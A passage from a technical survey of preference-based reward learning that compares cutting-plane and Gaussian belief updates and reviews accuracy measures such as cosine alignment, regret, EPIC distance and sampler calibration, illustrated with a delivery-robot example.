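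A small volume also doesn't guarantee accurate weights, because a thin region can leave one weight completely undetermined, as in the recharging example. Zilberstein and colleagues give no advance bound for analytic-centre cuts and say the method can stall before the region's diameter is small. Shi and Knox make the stronger claim that the region shrinks to a desired tolerance, but this requires a rule for choosing each cut's direction as well as the point it passes through. They report no experiments showing how the method behaves in practice.

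Shi and Knox also present it as an advantage that the remaining region is always free of conflicts. Every cut passes through the interior, so any answer, even a mistaken one, leaves a non-empty region. The designer therefore cannot detect mistakes by checking whether the region is empty.

### Cuts and sieving in the heart-transplant study

Zilberstein and colleagues' combination of analytic-centre cuts and sieving relies on the fact that finding the respondent's favourite outcome reveals the weights w*. They describe each possible outcome of the transplant system by a vector x of six non-negative numbers, scaled to length one. Since x·w* is largest when x points in the same direction as w*, the respondent's favourite vector is w* itself, scaled to length one.

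1. Ask up to 30 cutting-plane questions, and stop early if the region is already small enough.
2. Cover the possible outcomes with a finite set of candidates, and choose the one closest in direction to the analytic centre as the current favourite.
3. Use linear programs to delete every candidate that can't beat the favourite under any remaining weights.
4. Have the respondent sort a random sample of candidates through pairwise comparisons. Make the best one the new favourite, and delete candidates again using the new order.
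5. Repeat step 4 until few candidates remain, then find the best by direct comparison.

For the cuts in step 1, they choose the direction in which the barrier is flattest at the centre, because the region tends to be longest in that direction. At their tolerance of 0.05, the set in step 2 contains millions of candidates, but the program filters them in seconds.

The simulations used error-free answers and 20 random weight vectors at each tolerance. Choosing questions at random didn't reach the target within 250 questions. At tight tolerances, sieving alone needed more than 100, and cuts alone needed up to about 50. The combined method needed fewer questions than sieving or cuts alone. It needed about as many as binary search, which has a nearly optimal bound but is more sensitive to noise.

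The participants needed about 40 questions on average, with a range of 17 to 74. A distance of 0.05 between unit vectors is an angle of about three degrees, and narrowing six non-negative weights to within that angle takes about 18 bits. A two-way comparison yields at most one bit on average, so the method used roughly twice the minimum number of questions. The third possible answer, "too close to call", can convey more than one bit. The average excludes people who gave up, typically after about eight questions, so it may not reflect how many questions most people would tolerate.

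Since nobody knows the participants' true weights, the study can't show how far the learned weights were from them.

### Perpendicular cuts

Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility*, address the missing guarantee. They start from a 2004 market research method by Toubia, Hauser and Simester, which cuts through the analytic centre, roughly across the longest axis of Sonnevend's ellipsoid. This works well in practice, but successive cuts can be almost parallel, so the region isn't guaranteed to shrink in every direction.

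Wei and his co-authors use weights that sum to one and drop the last weight, which leaves n free weights. Each round places n perpendicular cuts through the centre of the smallest ball that encloses the region. Whatever the answers, the part that remains fits inside one of the 2ⁿ equal pieces of that ball, and the smallest ball around such a piece has radius

r√(1 − 1/n),

where r is the old radius and n is at least two. Repeating this shows that the largest possible error is below ε after at most

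n⌈2 log(2r₀/ε) / log(n/(n − 1))⌉

questions, where r₀ is the starting radius. For large n, log(n/(n − 1)) is about 1/n, so the bound grows roughly with n². If all non-negative weights are possible at first and ε is 0.05, it gives 20 questions for three weights, 165 for six and 700 for eleven. These are worst-case limits, and in numerical experiments with linear rewards the method converged about as fast as the 2004 method.

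Their worked example has true weights (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). The first centre is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which lies on the edge of the region and gives the third feature no weight. This happens because they drop the third weight before computing the ball. If they treated all three weights alike, the centre would be (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

The first answer removes 45 per cent of the region's area. The second removes only 9 per cent of what remains, because both cuts pass through a centre that the method chose before the first answer. After two rounds (four questions), the centre is about (0.27, 0.48, 0.25), and the radius has fallen from 0.71 to about 0.22, well below the guaranteed 0.35. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that fixing n cuts per round can reduce the average progress per question.

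Their method also assumes that the designer can construct the necessary options. One question in the example compares a product with attributes (1, 1, 0) to one with attributes (0.78, 0.60, 0.39), a comparison that a real person may find difficult.

### Gaussian beliefs

A Gaussian belief keeps a mean vector μ and a covariance matrix Σ. It is a full probability distribution, but it takes no more numbers than an ellipsoid with its centre. With noisy answers, the designer can obtain one by a Laplace approximation, which puts the mean at the peak of the posterior and matches the curvature of the log density there. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, gives the covariance for linear rewards and logistic answers as

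Σ ≈ (σ₀⁻² I + Σ_k p_k(1 − p_k) Δ_k Δ_kᵀ)⁻¹,

where σ₀² is the prior variance of each weight, the sum runs over all answers, and p_k is the predicted probability of answer k. Each answer increases the precision only along its own feature difference. An answer to a question with a predicted split of 50 to 50 adds about 25 times as much as one with a split of 99 to 1, if the feature differences have the same length.

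The prior is needed to guarantee a peak at a finite weight vector. If a weight vector correctly predicts every answer, making it longer always raises the likelihood.

An extended Kalman filter updates the belief after each new answer without refitting it to all the answers. It treats an answer as a noisy measurement of its predicted probability and approximates that probability by a linear function near the current mean. For a linear reward, the filter processes a new answer with feature difference Δ in the following steps.

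1. Compute the predicted probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−μ·Δ)) and its gradient g = p(1 − p)Δ.
2. Compute the gain K = Σg / (gᵀΣg + V), where V is the assumed measurement variance.
3. Replace μ with μ + K(1 − p), and Σ with Σ − KgᵀΣ.

Suppose the delivery robot's mean is (−2, −1), the covariance is the identity matrix and V = 0.25. The respondent chooses two extra steps over one patch, so Δ = (−1, 2) and p = 0.5. The mean moves to (−2.22, −0.56), which raises the exchange rate from two steps per patch to four. The variance along Δ falls from 1 to 0.44, while the variance perpendicular to it stays at 1. The Laplace formula gives the same covariance if it uses the old mean to compute p. Later answers can correct the mean, but the filter never recomputes the linear approximation it made for an earlier answer.

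*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* applies such a filter, called PreferenceEKF, to neural-network rewards. A network has too many parameters for a full covariance matrix, so the method keeps a Gaussian over a 200-dimensional subspace of the parameter space. For a reward with ten linear weights, a designer could keep a Gaussian over all the weights instead.

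PreferenceEKF predicted unseen preferences as well as or better than four other methods on 12 simulated control tasks with 60 noisy comparisons each. It trained about five times as fast as an ensemble of networks and more than 40 times as fast as a Markov chain sampler for the last layer. It drew 100 samples while the ensemble had only five networks, but PreferenceEKF still did best when every method used five. Its predicted probabilities also had the lowest calibration error on the one task where calibration was measured. None of the methods did well with labels from many different people, and a Gaussian has only one peak, so it can't represent two groups with opposite tastes. The experiments didn't test linear rewards with error-free answers.

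### A Gaussian for a sharp-edged region

Hard cuts work poorly with both kinds of update. The posterior is flat inside the region and zero outside it, so its curvature is zero at every interior point and the Laplace approximation gives no finite covariance. The designer has to assume some noise or match the Gaussian's mean and covariance to those of the region.

The second option still misrepresents the belief at its edges. On the delivery robot's arc of 12.5 degrees, the uniform belief has a standard deviation of 3.6 degrees. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation puts 8.3 per cent of its probability outside the arc, on exchange rates that the answers have ruled out. Its density is 38 per cent too high in the middle and 69 per cent too low just inside the ends.

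This can lead the robot to ask useless questions. The respondent has already shown that a patch is worth no more than four steps, but the Gaussian gives a 4 per cent chance that she would now answer differently. Repeating the question would therefore appear to provide 0.25 bits of information, although it would provide none.

The problem grows with the number of features. With ten features, directions have nine degrees of freedom, and a Gaussian that matches the mean and covariance of a small, round feasible region puts about 28 per cent of its probability outside that region. Discarding Gaussian samples that contradict an answer helps, but the remaining samples are still too concentrated near the middle.

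### When a centre is enough

For some decisions, the right centre contains everything the robot needs. Because the reward is linear, the average reward of a trajectory over the belief is the reward under the average weights:

E[w·f(ξ)] = E[w]·f(ξ).

A robot that must act now, solely to maximise expected reward, needs just the mean of w. The analytic and volumetric centres only approximate this mean, which depends on the prior and on how the designer fixes the scale of w.

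A centre is also enough when the remaining region is too small to affect the choice. The designer can check this by solving the linear programs for the smallest and largest reward difference.

The robot needs a distribution when the candidates disagree and it can do more than pick the best average. Suppose a shortcut crosses two patches and saves seven steps. The middle of the arc has a rate of 2.70, which favours the shortcut, but 15 per cent of the uniform belief has a rate above 3.5, which favours the road. To decide whether another question is worth the respondent's time, the robot needs that percentage and the size of the possible losses. A cautious robot may accept a 15 per cent chance of a small loss but not of a large one.

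When answers are error-free, the designer doesn't have to commit to one summary, because the list of constraint directions is enough to compute any of them. A program can use a centre to choose most questions and draw samples from the same constraints when a decision depends on a probability. A Gaussian is more useful when answers are noisy and updates have to be fast, because the noise already blurs the edges that a Gaussian can't represent.

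## Accuracy measured against the true weights

A designer who simulates the respondent chooses the true weights w*, and can therefore compare any belief with them, whether the program stores that belief as particles, samples or a centre. Researchers can make the same comparison with human teachers by telling them which reward to teach. They can't make it with an ordinary user, because nobody knows that user's w*.

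### Two kinds of alignment

Let w* and every candidate have length one, and let w̄ = E[w] be the belief's mean vector. The mean-direction alignment ρ is the cosine of the angle between w̄ and w*. The expected alignment φ is the average cosine between a candidate and w*:

ρ = w̄·w* / ‖w̄‖ and φ = E[w·w*] = w̄·w*.

It follows that

φ = ‖w̄‖ρ.

The length ‖w̄‖ is close to one if the candidates point in similar directions and close to zero if they cancel out. So ρ measures only where the belief is centred, while φ also falls as the belief spreads.

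The two differ most after a single well-aimed answer. If the constraint direction equals w*, the remaining half-sphere is centred on w*, so ρ = 1. With three features, the cosine with w* is uniform between 0 and 1 on that half-sphere, which gives φ = 0.50. With d features,

φ = Γ(d/2) / (√π Γ((d+1)/2)) ≈ √(2/(πd)),

where Γ is the gamma function. This is about 0.26 for ten features and 0.15 for thirty.

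For the delivery robot, the belief is uniform on an arc. If the arc extends h radians to each side of its middle, the mean vector has length sin(h)/h.

| Belief | ‖w̄‖ | ρ | φ | Average angle to w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any answer | 0 | undefined | 0 | 90° |
| After "two extra steps over one patch" | 0.637 | 0.141 | 0.090 | 82° |
| After "one patch over four extra steps" | 0.998 | 0.9995 | 0.997 | 3.4° |

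Published papers use the same name for both measures. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* defines its "alignment metric" as ρ, whereas Bıyık and colleagues, in their comparison of volume removal and information gain, use φ, the cosine averaged over 100 samples. Both papers credit Sadigh and colleagues. A reader who compares the two papers' learning curves could therefore mistake a difference in definition for a difference in learning speed.

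If the samples come from the unit ball, the designer has to normalise them before computing φ. Under hard cuts, their average length is d/(d + 1), so skipping this step would reduce φ by a third with two features and by 9 per cent with ten.

Authors also differ in when they measure alignment. Bıyık, Anari and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes*, compared methods by their alignment after 30 questions, using the same 100 random reward functions for each method. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* instead compares the area under the alignment curve, so methods that learn early score higher. The two measures can rank the same methods differently.

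### Distance and worst-case error

Bıyık uses the squared distance between the true and learned weights in simulations where several people with different tastes answer the questions. The program learns one weight vector per person and must match the learned vectors to the true ones before adding up the distances.

For one respondent, squared distance also shows how much of the error comes from spread. The average squared distance from a candidate to w* is 2(1 − φ), and it splits into two parts:

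2(1 − φ) = (1 − ‖w̄‖²) + ‖w̄ − w*‖².

The first part is the belief's variance, and the second is the squared distance from its mean vector to w*. After the first delivery answer, the total is 1.82, and about two thirds of it comes from the squared distance. After the second answer, the total is 0.005, and about four fifths of it is variance. More answers would mostly help by narrowing the belief, since its mean is already close to w*.

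In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) consider the error of the worst candidate the robot could pick. If answers are error-free and cosine is the measure, this worst-case error is the largest value of 1 − w·w* in the feasible region. It is 1.99 after the first delivery answer and 0.01 after the second. A correct answer can lower φ, but it can never increase the worst-case error, because the region only shrinks.

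The feasible region from error-free slider answers lies inside the region from plain choices, so Wilde and colleagues conclude that the slider's worst-case error is never larger. This doesn't guarantee a higher ρ or φ for every respondent, because a smaller region can have its centre further from w*.

### Cosines and units

Cosines near one can make weights look more accurate than they are, because for small angles the gap between the cosine and one grows with the square of the angle. For example, the weights (−2, −1) have a cosine of 0.990 with w* = (−3, −1), but they imply an exchange rate of two steps per patch instead of three. The target cosine of 0.8 that Mirenzi and Admoni use with ten features corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees.

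The cosine also depends on the units of the features. Suppose the estimate is (−3, −2), which implies 1.5 steps per patch. Its cosine with w* is

(9 + 2) / (√13 × √10) = 0.965.

If the designer instead records distance in metres, with ten metres to a step, the second feature's values grow tenfold and its weights shrink tenfold. The vectors become (−3, −0.2) and (−3, −0.1), and the cosine rises to 0.999. Each reward function still gives every trajectory the same score as before, so the preferences don't change and the estimated exchange rate is still wrong by a factor of two. Depending on the unit of distance, the cosine for the same mistake can be anywhere from 0.943 to almost one.

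The number of bits also changes if the designer starts from a uniform prior in the new units. The first two delivery answers give 4.8 bits when the robot counts steps and 8.0 bits when it measures in metres.

Comparing alignment between tasks is therefore risky. The six lunar lander features in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* include a heading angle, a path length, a vertical speed and a flight duration. An alignment of 0.9 on this task may not be as good as 0.9 on a driving task with different features and scales.

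One remedy is to multiply each weight by its feature's standard deviation over a fixed set of trajectories. If mud varies by 1 patch and distance by 3 steps, w* and the estimate become (−3, −3) and (−3, −6), with a cosine of 0.949. Changing the units no longer matters, because a feature's standard deviation grows by the same factor as its weight shrinks. If S is the covariance matrix of the features, the general form is

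w·Sw* / √((w·Sw)(w*·Sw*)).

This is the correlation between the two reward functions across the chosen trajectories. Its value does not change with the units but does change with the trajectories, so the designer should choose a set that resembles the robot's future tasks.

### How wide the belief is

Measures of spread don't need w*, so they also work with real users. One is the remaining volume, which in bits is log₂(1/σ(R)). Another is entropy, −∫ p(w) log₂ p(w) dw. For a belief that is uniform on R, entropy is the logarithm of R's area, so each hard cut lowers the entropy by exactly the number of bits the cut gives. Entropy also works for soft updates, where the region never shrinks, but computing it requires the belief's density. The entropy of the particles' masses isn't a substitute, because resampling makes all N masses equal, and their entropy is then log₂ N however narrow the belief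 is.

Angular variance measures how much the candidates differ in direction. Common versions are 1 − ‖w̄‖ and 1 − ‖w̄‖². The second equals the sum of the variances of the individual weights, so the designer can see how much each feature contributes.

A region of possible weights can have a small volume but a large variance. In the earlier recharging example, the two delivery answers leave a wedge that covers 3.5 per cent of the sphere. Its variance is 0.39, and 86 per cent of that comes from the recharging weight. A round cap of the same area would have a variance of 0.07. In the wedge, φ is 0.53, although the same two answers gave 0.997 when there were only two features.

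This difference matters for choosing questions. Because w* is unknown, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, draw two candidates from the belief and treat one as the truth. They choose the question expected to give the highest average alignment between such pairs after it is answered, and the designer can choose the alignment measure. If the measure is the cosine, the average over independent pairs is w̄·w̄, or ‖w̄‖².

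In the wedge, ‖w̄‖² is 0.614. A question that halves the wedge's width and a question about whether recharging is good or bad each give one bit of information, but the first raises ‖w̄‖² to 0.616 and the second raises it to 0.864. Information gain therefore ranks the two questions equally, while the cosine version of Ellis and colleagues' rule scores the second much higher.

None of these measures can show that the belief is in the right place. In the earlier example of a mistaken answer, hard cuts left only exchange rates between four and five. That belief looks more precise than the correct belief between two and four, with 7.0 bits compared with 4.8. Its φ is 0.995, hardly below the correct belief's 0.997. Comparing the error with the spread makes the mistake obvious. The middle of the wrong arc is 5.8 degrees from w*, about seven times the arc's standard deviation of 0.8 degrees. For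 the correct belief, the distance is 1.9 degrees and the standard deviation is 3.6 degrees.

A missing feature, a wrong assumption about signs or a depleted particle filter can also produce a narrow belief in the wrong place.

### Distances between two beliefs

Sometimes the designer needs to compare two beliefs with each other, for example what a robot has learned and what its teacher thinks it has learned. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from q, in bits, is

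KL(p‖q) = ∫ p(w) log₂(p(w)/q(w)) dw.

Suppose p is uniform on R, q is uniform on a larger region R′, and R lies inside R′. Everywhere in R, the ratio of the densities is σ(R′)/σ(R), so

KL(p‖q) = log₂(σ(R′)/σ(R)).

The divergence in the other direction is infinite because q gives positive probability to weights that have zero probability under p. If neither region contains the other, the divergence is infinite in both directions, even if the regions are almost identical.

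The earth mover's distance avoids this problem. For two sets of particles, w_i and v_j, it is the minimum of

Σ_ij γ_ij arccos(w_i·v_j),

where γ_ij is the probability moved from w_i to v_j, and the total moved out of or into each particle must equal its mass. The correct arc between two and four steps per patch and the wrong arc between four and five share only a boundary, so their divergence is infinite, but their earth mover's distance is 7.6 degrees. If one of the beliefs is a single point at w*, the distance is simply the average angle to w*.

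Sampling error affects this distance strongly when there are many features. Two independent samples of N particles from the same belief are a positive distance apart. With ten features, that distance shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/9), so halving it takes about 500 times as many particles. The designer should therefore compare any measured distance with the distance between two samples of one belief.

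### Drift between a robot and its teacher

Mirenzi and Admoni use the term teacher-model drift for the lag, described earlier, between a robot's belief and a teacher's out-of-date model of it. Under hard cuts, if the teacher's model contains the robot's region, the drift in bits is the divergence above. Lessons that the teacher misses increase the drift. The teacher's own lesson adds the bits it gives the robot and subtracts the bits it removes from the teacher's model. A true statement by the robot about what it has learned subtracts the bits it removes from the teacher's model.

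The table continues the earlier example, in which a colleague taught the robot the answer about four extra steps and the teacher knew only the answer about two.

| Event | Change in drift | Drift afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The colleague teaches "one patch over four extra steps" | +3.8 | 3.8 |
| The teacher teaches "one patch over five extra steps" | 0 − 3.6 | 0.3 |
| The robot reports "one patch over four extra steps" | −0.3 | 0 |

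The teacher expected her lesson to give 3.6 bits, but the lesson only updated her own model. If the robot had reported the four-step answer first, the drift would have fallen from 3.8 bits to zero. If it had reported only its average direction, the teacher would have ruled out all weights more than 90 degrees from that direction, and the drift would have fallen by 0.9 bits. The gap is similar in Mirenzi and Admoni's own two-feature example, where a targeted statement removes all 2 bits of drift and a report of the average removes 0.68.

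Mirenzi and Admoni also prove that a lesson gives the robot at least as many bits as the teacher expects, minus the drift. This bound is often too weak to be useful. If the teacher in the example first shows that eight extra steps are better than three patches, she expects, based on her model, to give the robot 0.05 bits. With a drift of 3.8, the bound is negative, yet the lesson gives the robot 0.94 bits. They acknowledge that the bound can become uninformative when several colleagues have taught in different directions, and they use it only to argue that drift can be harmful.

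The earth mover's distance, which Mirenzi and Admoni use for their soft updates, also distinguishes beliefs that share a mean. In the delivery example, the initial drift of 3.8 bits corresponds to 84 degrees. A report of the average direction halves the angle to 42 degrees but removes only about a quarter of the bits, so the same repair can look larger in degrees than in bits.

In the simulations with four teachers, the distance jumped each time a new teacher took over if the robot reported nothing. It stayed within bounds when the robot reported the average, and fell steadily when the robot made targeted statements. Alignment was also higher in the conditions with less drift.

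The study with 101 people tested whether this helps human teachers. Each task showed the correct table setting, so the researchers knew w* and could compute φ. Participants alternated with a simulated co-teacher, two rounds at a time, without seeing its lessons. After 16 rounds, φ was higher with targeted statements than with no statements or with reports of the average. Both differences were statistically significant but small, at 0.30 and 0.24 standard deviations of the differences within participants. The robot couldn't observe participants' beliefs about it. It assumed that they took in every statement and updated their model the same way it did, so the higher φ doesn't prove that their models became more accurate.

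### Errors of the sampler

In a simulation, the gap between φ and one combines two errors. The exact posterior may be wide or off-centre because the answers so far carry too little information, an error that more answers reduce. The sample may also differ from the exact posterior, for example because a filter has lost most of its particles or a chain hasn't crossed a thin region, and only a better sampler reduces this error.

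A poor sampler can even score higher than the exact posterior. If the delivery robot's only remaining particle is at three steps per patch, φ is 1, while the exact posterior gives 0.997. Averaging over many runs doesn't reveal the problem either, because a single correct draw from the posterior has the right φ on average. φ can therefore look normal when the filter has almost no particles left.

The alignment ρ reacts differently to small samples. With N independent draws, the squared length of the sample's mean vector is on average

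‖w̄‖² + (1 − ‖w̄‖²)/N.

Random error adds the extra length in random directions, which lowers the measured ρ. With ten features and one perfectly aimed answer, the true ρ is 1, but the measured ρ would be about 0.94 with 100 draws and about 0.99 with 1,000.

### Calibration tests

The most direct test compares the sampler with a posterior that has a known answer. With two features, the arc formula gives the exact mean vector. With more features, the designer can use k constraint directions that are perpendicular to each other. By symmetry, these answers give exactly k bits, and the mean vector has length

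√k × Γ(d/2) / (√π Γ((d+1)/2)).

With ten features, this value is 0.26 after one answer and 0.82 after ten. The designer can also draw exact samples from this region by drawing uniformly from the sphere and flipping the signs of the constrained components where necessary. These samples provide a test at 10 bits, where rejection sampling would keep only one draw in 1,024.

Regions from real questions are less regular, so the designer also needs a test that doesn't require the exact posterior. Simulation-based calibration is one such test, and it relies on w* being a draw from the posterior when the simulation follows the sampler's assumptions.

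1. Draw w* from the sampler's prior.
2. Simulate answers to a series of questions, using the sampler's own likelihood.
3. Run the sampler and keep, say, 99 nearly independent draws.
4. Pick a quantity in advance, such as the weight on mud, and count how many draws have a lower value than w*.
5. Repeat this 1,000 times with new true weights.

If the sampler is correct, each count from 0 to 99 should occur about ten times. A sample that is too narrow produces too many counts near 0 and 99, because w* often lies outside it. A sample that is too wide, perhaps because of jitter, produces too many counts near the middle. A slope across the counts indicates that the samples are shifted to one side. The designer should repeat the test for several quantities, since a chain can sample the mud weight correctly but be stuck on the recharging weight. The cosine with w* is unsuitable, because w* always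 has the highest value.

A simpler check compares φ with ‖w̄‖². Under the same conditions, their averages over many runs are equal, once the designer corrects ‖w̄‖² for the sample size. If φ is lower on average than the corrected ‖w̄‖², the beliefs are too confident. In a single run the two can differ widely even when the belief is exactly right. After the first delivery answer, for example, φ is 0.09 and ‖w̄‖² is 0.41.

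Both tests require the simulated answers to follow the likelihood that the sampler uses. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, the simulated respondents make no mistakes, but the learner assumes that they do. Even a perfect sampler would fail the tests there, because its target distribution is wider than the answers justify. The designer should first test the sampler with answers that contain the assumed noise. If the sampler passes, a later failure with noiseless answers points to the likelihood as the cause.

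The questions must also not depend on w*, except through earlier answers. A robot that chooses its own questions meets this condition, but a teacher who knows w* doesn't, because she chooses her lessons to convey it. If the robot treats those lessons as ordinary answers, it ignores the information in her choice, and its φ can be higher on average than ‖w̄‖² even if the sampler is exact. The designer should therefore test the sampler with random or robot-chosen questions before adding a teacher.

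## Accuracy measured by choices and behaviour

The angle between two weight vectors doesn't show whether a robot will take the right route. To find out, the designer can compare the belief's predictions with the respondent's choices, or compute what the robot would do and how much true reward it would lose. Some of these tests don't require knowing the true weights, w*, so they also work with real people.

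### Held-out comparisons

In the simplest test, the designer holds out some of the respondent's answers when updating the belief. The agreement of a weight vector w is the share of these held-out answers with w·Δ > 0, where Δ is the answer's feature difference. To score a belief, the designer can average this share over all candidates or compute it for a single guess, such as the mean direction.

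Log-likelihood also takes the belief's confidence into account. For n held-out answers y₁, …, y_n, it is

(1/n) Σ_k log₂ P(y_k),

where P(y_k) is the average of P(y_k | w) over the belief. Under hard cuts, P(y_k) is the share of the belief that agrees with the answer, or 1 − V. The loss on one answer, −log₂ P(y_k), therefore equals the number of bits that the answer would give if the designer used it for an update.

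The table shows both measures for the delivery robot's belief after the first two answers. That belief is uniform on the arc between two and four steps per patch.

| Held-out question | True answer | Share of belief that agrees | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patch or two extra steps | steps | 100% | 0 |
| Two patches or five extra steps | steps | 62% | 0.69 |
| Two patches or seven extra steps | mud | 85% | 0.24 |
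| Ten patches or 28 extra steps | steps | 45% | 1.16 |

The average agreement is 73 per cent and the average loss is 0.52 bits. The mean direction, with a rate of 2.70, gets the first three answers right and the last one wrong.

With real people, one careless answer can have zero probability under hard cuts, which makes the loss infinite. Scoring therefore needs a soft likelihood, and the score also depends on the assumed noise. Wilde and colleagues note that log-likelihood has no direct interpretation, so it is better for comparing methods than for judging a single result. Agreement is easier to interpret, but the respondent's mistakes limit it too. If she errs 5 per cent of the time, even w* will agree with only about 95 per cent of her answers.

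Accuracy also depends on the held-out questions. If every question compares one patch with an even number of steps, all the weights in the arc score 100 per cent, whether their rate is 2.1 or 3.9. Good predictions don't guarantee a good reward function either. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests separately whether a new way of asking brings people's choices closer to a preference model and whether it improves the learned reward. Questions about the change in expected return led to better rewards, but questions about regret didn't do so consistently.

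### Ranking agreement

A respondent can also put several trajectories in order. Kendall's tau compares two orders by counting pairs:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

A rank correlation is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Suppose a town has three routes, and each move from one to the next avoids one patch but adds an even number of steps.

| Route | Patches | Steps | Reward under (−3, −1) | Reward under (−3, −2) |
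|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field | 2 | 10 | −16 | −26 |
| Lane | 1 | 12 | −15 | −27 |
| Road | 0 | 18 | −18 | −36 |

The estimate (−3, −2) has a cosine similarity of 0.965 with w*, but it ranks the field above the lane. This puts one of the three pairs in the wrong order, so τ = 0.33. Every weight vector inside the final arc orders all three pairs correctly, so τ = 1.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) also measures how well a reward function matches a person's preferences, but the person compares probability distributions over trajectories. This matters when the same plan can have different outcomes.

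Ellis and colleagues use a ranking measure that reflects how far apart the trajectories are in reward, as well as their order. Each of the two weight vectors being compared gives every trajectory in a list a probability proportional to exp(w·f(ξ)), and the measure is the Euclidean distance between the two lists of probabilities. This distance depends on the lengths of the vectors. In the three-route town, (−3, −1) and (−6, −2) are 0.23 apart, although no error-free comparison can distinguish them. When answers are error-free, the designer should scale both vectors to the same length before measuring the distance.

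### Regret

Regret is the true reward that the robot loses by acting on learned weights. If ξ_w is the best available trajectory under w, then

regret(w) = w*·f(ξ_{w*}) − w*·f(ξ_w).

In the three-route town, the lane is the best route under every candidate in the final arc, so regret is zero even though the belief still covers 12.5 degrees. Under the estimate (−3, −2), the field is the best route, because the two extra steps to the lane are penalised more than a patch of mud. Taking the field gives a regret of 16 − 15 = 1, the value of one step.

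The average regret over the belief can differ from the regret of the mean weights. Suppose a robot in a new town must either cross two patches of mud or take five extra steps. Candidates with a rate below 2.5 make up 38 per cent of the belief. Acting on any of them means crossing the mud, for a regret of 1, so the average regret is 0.38. Acting on the mean weights means taking the extra steps, which has no regret. The average is the expected regret of a robot that acts on a candidate drawn at random from the belief, whereas a robot that maximises expected reward would act on the mean weights. Mirenzi and Admoni average regret over the belief, while *Improving through Interaction* computes it for a single estimate.

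Regret grows with the length of w*, so researchers often divide it by the best achievable reward. Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, report this ratio as a percentage, averaged over the belief. The percentage depends on parts of the trip that the robot can't change. In the three-route town, choosing the field instead of the lane gives a regret of 6.7 per cent, but this falls to 0.9 per cent if every route has 100 more steps.

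### EPIC distance

Computing regret requires a planner, and a poor planner can make a good reward function look bad. *Quantifying differences in reward functions* (Gleave et al., 2021) introduced EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which compares two reward functions without planning. It uses R(s, a, s′), the reward for a single move in which the robot takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. The calculation has three steps.

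1. Replace each reward function R with

   C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

   where γ is the discount factor, A is a random action, and S and S′ are independent random states from the same distribution.

2. Compute the correlation r between the two new functions over a chosen distribution of moves.

3. The distance is √((1 − r)/2), which runs from 0 to 1.

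The first step removes potential shaping, which is any extra reward of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some function Φ of the state. Suppose there is no discounting and the designer adds one point for each step toward the customer and subtracts one for each step away. Every complete route between the same two places then gains the same total, so the best route doesn't change. The correlation stays the same if a reward function is multiplied by a positive number or if a constant is added to the reward for every move.

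For the delivery robot, removing the constant can hide the error that the designer wants to measure. Each move takes exactly one step, so the step weight adds the same amount to every move. If the chosen distribution contains only moves before delivery, (−3, −1) and (−3, −2) have an EPIC distance of zero. This would be appropriate for a robot that never stops moving, because it can't avoid steps. But the delivery robot stops at the customer's door, so the designer should add a final state in which it takes no more steps and receives no more reward. The step penalty then applies only before delivery, so it no longer cancels out.

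Wulfe and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, propose a related distance that uses an approximate model of how the environment responds to actions. The distance evaluates rewards only on moves close to those in the training data. In simulated physical tasks, it was significantly better than the baseline measures at predicting how well learned rewards would work for planning. Wulfe and colleagues suggest using such distances to check that a retrained reward function hasn't moved too far from an earlier version that worked well.

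### Tests without w*

The measures differ in what the designer has to know.

| Measure | Information needed | Works with an ordinary user |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement and log-likelihood | Answers to held-out comparisons | Yes |
| Ranking agreement | The respondent's order of some trajectories | Yes, for short lists |
| Regret | w*, a planner and one or more environments | No |
| EPIC distance | w* and a distribution of moves | No |

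*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) objects that EPIC on its own reveals little about real-world accuracy, because people learn reward functions when they can't write down the true one. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) raises the same problem for reward learning in general and recommends sanity checks as a partial test. Held-out comparisons are another partial test, but they cover only the kinds of trajectories the respondent has seen.

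The designer can also replace w* with a second draw from the belief, as Ellis and colleagues do when choosing questions. The average regret or distance over many pairs of draws then measures how much the remaining uncertainty matters, but not whether the belief is close to w*.

### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

In the three-route town, the lane is best for every rate between two and six steps per patch. The field beats the road below a rate of four, and the road beats the field above it. Rates of three and five therefore lead to the same choice but different rankings. In general, the weights that make a given trajectory best form a cone, because each rival trajectory adds one linear inequality. The weights that also produce a particular ranking form a smaller cone inside it.

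Which of these cones matters depends on how the designer will use the reward. If the robot will only make this trip, the designer needs to learn nothing more once all the candidates have a rate between two and six. If the field or the lane might flood, the designer also needs to know the rest of the ranking.

Information gain does not account for this distinction. Bıyık and colleagues' library *APReL* also offers a rule based on regret, which they recommend when the goal is to find the best trajectory rather than the reward itself. The rule, from work by Wilde, Kulić and Smith in 2020, selects two probable candidates for which the best trajectory under each scores poorly under the other. The respondent then compares those two trajectories. In the three-route town, the lane is the best route for candidates with rates of three and five, so their regret is zero and the rule gives no weight to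 telling them apart. The method needs a planner that can find the best trajectory for any candidate.

Ellis and colleagues avoid this requirement by letting the designer choose a measure of similarity between reward functions. For each question Q, their rule computes

Σ_q E[P(q | w) P(q | w′) s(w, w′)] / E[P(q | w)],

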